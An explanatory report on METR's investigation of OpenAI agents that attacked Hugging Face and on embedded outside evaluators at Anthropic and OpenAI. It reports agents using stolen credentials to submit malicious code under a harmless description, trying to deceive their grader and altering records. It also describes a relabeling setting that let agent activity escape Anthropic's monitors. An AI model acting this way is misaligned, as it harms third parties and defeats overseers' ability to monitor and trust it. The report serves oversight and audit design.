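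With the fuller data, the team discovered that agents had altered parts of some of the records, which the earlier drafts had missed. All the alterations it found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. It also learned that it had mistaken an agent's name in the messages for a stage in one of the agents' projects. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, readers would have had no way to discover either problem.

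The random check is worth copying because it lets outsiders learn how complete the evidence is without seeing any of it. OpenAI tried to confirm the team's result by running a larger version of the check, though only OpenAI could have run it.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged only a million tokens, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. By comparison, the Study 329 team spent a thousand hours on its 93 patient forms.

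The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They spot-checked the analysis, but it was often as hard to follow as the transcripts. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team had no time to read much of the output from several of its twelve searches. The figure of about 700 attackers also came from an AI classification.

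Using GPT-5.6 Sol caused a further problem because it was also one of the models that had carried out the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI reader suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious. The investigators saw no sign that the model was deliberately lying to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had been.

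This makes some findings more reliable than others. The team checked its estimated times against exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions, and they matched well. It had no similar check for the agents' motives, which it inferred from excerpts that an AI had selected. A model from another company might have caught some errors, but OpenAI would be reluctant to send its transcripts to a competitor. An open model running on OpenAI's own computers would avoid that problem.

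METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in six days without AI.

### What a redaction statement tells a reader

In a "redaction summary statement" near the front of the OpenAI investigation, METR states that, except where the text notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a nearly identical statement.

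Suppose that OpenAI had deleted a paragraph showing that its staff knew about the message board in June. Nobody outside would suspect a gap without a redaction statement, which would force the investigators to mark the deletion, qualify the statement or make a false declaration. Marked deletions also show readers where to be careful. For example, according to a note in the text, OpenAI removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. Someone interested in the causes of the attack then knows that relevant information exists and that OpenAI is withholding it.

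The statement covers only what OpenAI removed from the report, not records that the investigators never saw or questions that they had agreed not to ask. It also depends on the investigators' view of what was important, and it reassures a reader only if they were free to publish a less favorable statement. METR also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and a redaction statement cannot show how much such changes soften a report's tone.

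### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics argued that the investigation should not be called independent because OpenAI had set the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the data and edited the report, and could decline to invite the same people next time. They contrasted this with US air-accident investigations, in which a federal agency does not need the airline's permission, and some wanted a law requiring similar access after serious AI incidents. One thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when they realized that the agents had begun coordinating before the period the investigation was allowed to cover. Most of this criticism targeted OpenAI, and several critics praised the work itself.

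METR says it accepted the terms mainly because its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and because it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. It acknowledges that these concerns influenced its judgment during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions, but it stands by its findings. This admission is unusually candid, and it also confirms much of what the critics feared, since readers cannot tell which judgments were affected.

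The findings seem too damaging to OpenAI to be a whitewash, since they describe hundreds of its agents attacking another company and trying to deceive the system that graded them. OpenAI could have stopped after the first visit, but it provided more data when the investigators reported that theirs was incomplete. The limits on scope probably protected the company more than the editing did, because they kept the investigators from examining its safeguards, training methods and response.

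The public has mostly OpenAI's account of those subjects. The company published a 37-page report on the same day, covering the events before and after the attack. According to Forlini, the report makes clear that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate but omits the exact prompt the agents received. The investigators did not see the report in advance and had no mandate to check it. If they had withdrawn in protest, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its agents' reasoning.

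Outsiders have another source for the attack itself. Hugging Face published an analysis of records from its own systems in July and counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI had no control over those records. Both they and the transcripts show that the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July.

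### What a full inquiry would need

Shortly before the first visit, METR had proposed conditions for investigating such incidents thoroughly. The Decoder summarizes these conditions, and the investigation at OpenAI met only some of them.

| Proposed condition | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for one week |
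| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
| Ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behavior changes | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, plus time for writing |

METR accepts that a narrower investigation can give the public the basic facts sooner, and its investigation at OpenAI did so within about six weeks of the attack. Ablation tests would give the most information about causes, but they are expensive because they require retraining a model, and only the company could run them.

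Access to the main model would take fewer resources and make the findings much easier to check. Investigators could give it only solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated, then give it impossible ones and compare. A second team could repeat the experiment, which isn't possible when the findings come from reading old transcripts. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it, which suggests the model still exists and that approved investigators could one day run it.

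## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR had to negotiate its investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, and its team spent only six days on site. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work within an AI company with access close to an employee's. They would already be there when something went wrong. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators, but the terms the companies later announced differ considerably.

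### From a three-week trial to a public promise

In a small trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the monitoring covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing a single setting relabeled an agent's activity so that the monitors ignored it. METR also found a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day. An auditor who could only send prompts to a model would have had almost no chance of finding either fault.

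Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the general case for evaluators working inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

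In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators. He wanted them to report incidents, verify that the company kept its safety commitments, and help assess how it trained its models, as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

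More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
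- Each company admits several organizations and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, subject only to a time-limited redaction process for a few protected interests.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

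The second condition matters most for checking an audit, because a reader who cannot see the evidence can still learn from a disagreement between two teams that saw it. The third condition is weaker than it looks, because intellectual property is one of the protected interests and a company can apply that label to much of what evaluators see.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cites two unnamed people who said that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The talks were changing quickly, so some of these demands may have been opening positions.

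The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that two safeguards were under discussion: company employees would watch embedded teams as they worked, and nobody embedded at one company could work at another at the same time. A third person said that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, if a new training method made a model both much more capable and harder to monitor, an evaluator would struggle to explain the danger without mentioning the method.

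The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR had a security incident in August 2026, and OpenAI dismissed researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR, which the researchers denied. Embedded evaluators also learn things by accident, for example by overhearing a conversation about a failed experiment, and redaction cannot remove that knowledge.

Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, activity logs, offices away from unrelated work, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, evaluators might be less of a risk than the company's own researchers, who may be free to move straight to a rival. Having employees watch the evaluators seems a worse idea, since few people would criticize their manager's safety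 work to an evaluator while a colleague was listening.

Companies also have a legal reason to be cautious, because an evaluator's notes could end up in a lawsuit. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. OpenAI has particular reason to worry, since it had to give 20 million conversations to newspaper publishers. Companies that admit no evaluators avoid this risk, so a voluntary system can penalize those that take part.

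### What each company agreed to

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

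Anthropic gave up the right to veto publication, which it had held over METR's March review of Claude Opus 4.6. It can still require redactions in categories fixed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

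OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR is to examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

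The table combines the companies' announcements with the terms that the evaluators have disclosed.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in? | Six METR staff | Six people from Apollo, and staff from Goodfire, METR and Transluce; OpenAI must approve each Transluce member |
| For how long? | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
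| What do they see? | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff do | Material selected for each task, such as training records, unreleased models and monitoring data |
| Who sets the scope? | METR has a broad remit over models, safety practices and risk management | Each assessor agrees on a scope with OpenAI; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Who pays? | METR took no payment for its first assessment but used free access to models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
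| Who can redact or delay? | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Can evaluators disclose refusals? | METR can describe and criticize redactions | Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined; Apollo can explain how refusals limited its conclusions |

Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's program fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to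 an employee's.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but considers the program a retreat from Altman's promise. He makes an exception for Goodfire, whose work seems to him more like a contractor's. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some.

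Apollo's terms limit how it can talk to OpenAI's staff and what it can publish from those conversations. OpenAI has approved a list of employees in advance, and Apollo can ask to speak to others. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish something based on these discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

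Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks in October. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the monitor's logs or if OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise it could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule makes published findings easier to check, because they rest on records or a formal statement instead of one person's memory. But it also lets OpenAI influence whether Apollo can report facts that may not appear in any record, and an engineer who needs approval to talk may decide to say nothing.

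### What GovAI wanted instead

Writing for the research organization GovAI before either company had announced its detailed terms, Charnock and colleagues divided the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern their work, what they publish, and whom they alert to a serious problem.

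They recommend starting with how the company monitors its AI agents, what the agents are permitted to do, and whether its models are aligned. Evaluators should work inside the company continuously and receive any additional information they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. They should publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company should then publish a plan for acting on the recommendations, or explain why it rejects them.

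Anthropic's ongoing arrangement is closer to this than OpenAI's short pilots. However, OpenAI handles disputes better because Transluce has a clear way to appeal past the staff it is assessing. It can go to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so it could see whether the public version is misleading. But it belongs to the foundation behind the company and is not a second team of auditors.

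Neither company's evaluators have any legal power. Anthropic compared its arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Gyges argued in September that METR could not meaningfully check Anthropic, partly because Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues more broadly that independent evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a few companies. Better publication terms would not remove that dependence.

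### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a design that could make Apollo's work easier for others to check. Apollo is looking for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. It will assess four separate claims instead of giving one overall verdict on safety. The second and third columns below list ways another team might test each claim.

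| Claim | What would count against it | What a second team would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training tasks on which subversion earned a higher reward | The tasks and the training records |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | One confirmed case in a fair test | The same model and freedom to design new tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt | The activity logs and some way to tell whether they are complete |
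| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Known cases that the monitors missed | The monitors and a collection of known cases |

A second team could dispute one claim without redoing the work on the other three. It could also build on the first team's results, for example by trying new attacks instead of repeating the ones that failed. The third claim is the hardest to establish because OpenAI's agents produce enormous logs, and a search that finds nothing may have missed an attempt.

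Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on training and the other on the remaining claims, and each will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Redacting that evidence could leave readers with a claim and Apollo's verdict on it, but little of the support for that verdict.

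### The first published result

On 5 November, METR published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

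METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure depends heavily on the method.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
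| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A second team with the same data might therefore reproduce the 1.9 exactly and still think 1.4 is the better answer. METR offers two explanations for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

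METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. The 80% estimate is the number that matters most to anyone worried about AI building its own successors, and the one that depends most on METR's judgment.

Readers can do little to check that judgment. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets. By contrast, in its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that the redactions made no large difference to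 its conclusions.

The redaction rights also seem broader than those Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. The October terms let Anthropic require redactions only in narrow categories, but METR's redaction statement for this assessment gives Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information. The work began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's promise, so Anthropic and METR may have agreed on the broader terms before then. If so, readers have yet to see a report written under the narrower terms.

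Through METR's access, the public still learned something it could not have learned from Anthropic alone. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate of a factor just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had read both versions could tell how much the public statement left out, though it was not false.

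METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic therefore allowed at least one important disagreement to appear, and the redactions do not look like an attempt to hide bad news.

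A British parliamentary committee wanted to see more of the report, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

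OpenAI's pilots are at an earlier stage. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to start in early December, and Apollo's four-month pilot will run into 2027.

### Giving two teams the same question

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has argued that access is not evidence. For its assessment, for example, METR had far more access than most outside evaluators, but the public received few of the facts behind its estimate. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has similarly said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

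A company could help readers without releasing more evidence by asking two organizations the same question. The teams would work separately and write down their answers before comparing them. If METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled and the other team estimated a factor of 1.3, readers would know that the secret evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Agreement would be reassuring as long as the teams did not share assumptions or rely on the same summary from the company.

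Brinsa reports that most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which suggests that some did not. As a smaller step, METR could by itself publish the staff's individual estimates without names. This would show how far they disagreed while revealing almost nothing about Anthropic's technology.

Two teams can also estimate how much both of them missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals they cannot see all at once. Suppose two teams search the same logs for cases of misbehavior. The first finds $n_1 = 40$ cases and the second finds $n_2 = 50$, with $m = 20$ cases on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's cases. If it also found half of all the cases, the total is about

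$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 50}{20} = 100.$$

Together the teams found 70 different cases, so about 30 remain undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because obvious cases are likely to appear on both lists while subtle ones appear on neither. If both teams used the same AI model to read the logs, they would have the same blind spots, which would make the estimate worse. The estimate also covers only the logs the company gave them.

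METR and Apollo will both look for misbehavior during training at OpenAI, so they could each review the same sample of records. They would need to agree on what counts as misbehavior, since Apollo's focus is narrower than METR's. OpenAI would have to let them compare confidential findings, and it would have to host and support two teams doing some of the same work. Having a second team check only a random sample of the first team's findings would cost less, but it would find few of the cases the first team missed.

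### Preserving the evidence

A team repeating the evaluation a year later needs the same models, logs and documents. Since embedded evaluators may not be able to take copies, most of this material will stay on the company's computers. The company could promise to keep it for a fixed period, and the evaluators could publish a hash of each file, much as PhysioNet does for its downloads. The later team could then check that nobody had altered the files, without either team publishing them.

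Interviews are harder to preserve. METR's conclusions rest partly on conversations with about 15 people, who may leave or remember events differently next year. Each could approve a written summary for the sealed file. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a third party could hold evaluators' notes in escrow. This would protect the notes from the company, but a court could still demand them. Lawyers may therefore want to delete the records a second team would need.

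### Publishing the test code

Evaluators can publish their code more easily than their evidence. Others could then check the code for mistakes, run it on models they can access, and ask a company to run it on models they cannot. Transluce plans to use some of its own tools and tests at OpenAI, and these would be good candidates for release.

One of OpenAI's restrictions may help others reproduce Transluce's findings. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public findings will all concern released models. Anyone with an account could try to repeat the tests that need only prompts and answers. They would not see the raw chains of thought that Transluce can read, so they might confirm that a model deceives users without learning why. The restriction also has a serious drawback, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased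 model, and a similar model would be missing from Transluce's public report.

Code for attacking a company's monitors should stay private until the company has fixed the faults the code exploits. A second team can then confirm that the attack no longer works, but can confirm that it once worked only if the company has kept a copy of the old system.

### Rotating the evaluators

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see its problems as the staff do. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, or having colleagues who are not embedded check their findings. Rotation could also be used to regularly recheck earlier findings. A new team could answer one of the old questions from the preserved files before reading its predecessor's report, then publish any differences between the two answers.

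New teams take time to learn a company's systems, and few organizations can do the work. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so swapping its two teams would bring in new people but not a new organization. Waiting periods and a ban on working at two companies at once would protect secrets, but they would make suitable replacements even scarcer.

A government body could do the second review without adding another private evaluator. White's letter mentions Anthropic's work with the UK AI Security Institute on the security of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic let the institute's specialists read METR's full evidence in confidence, they could tell Byrne's committee whether they would have reached the same estimate, without revealing any secrets to the committee.
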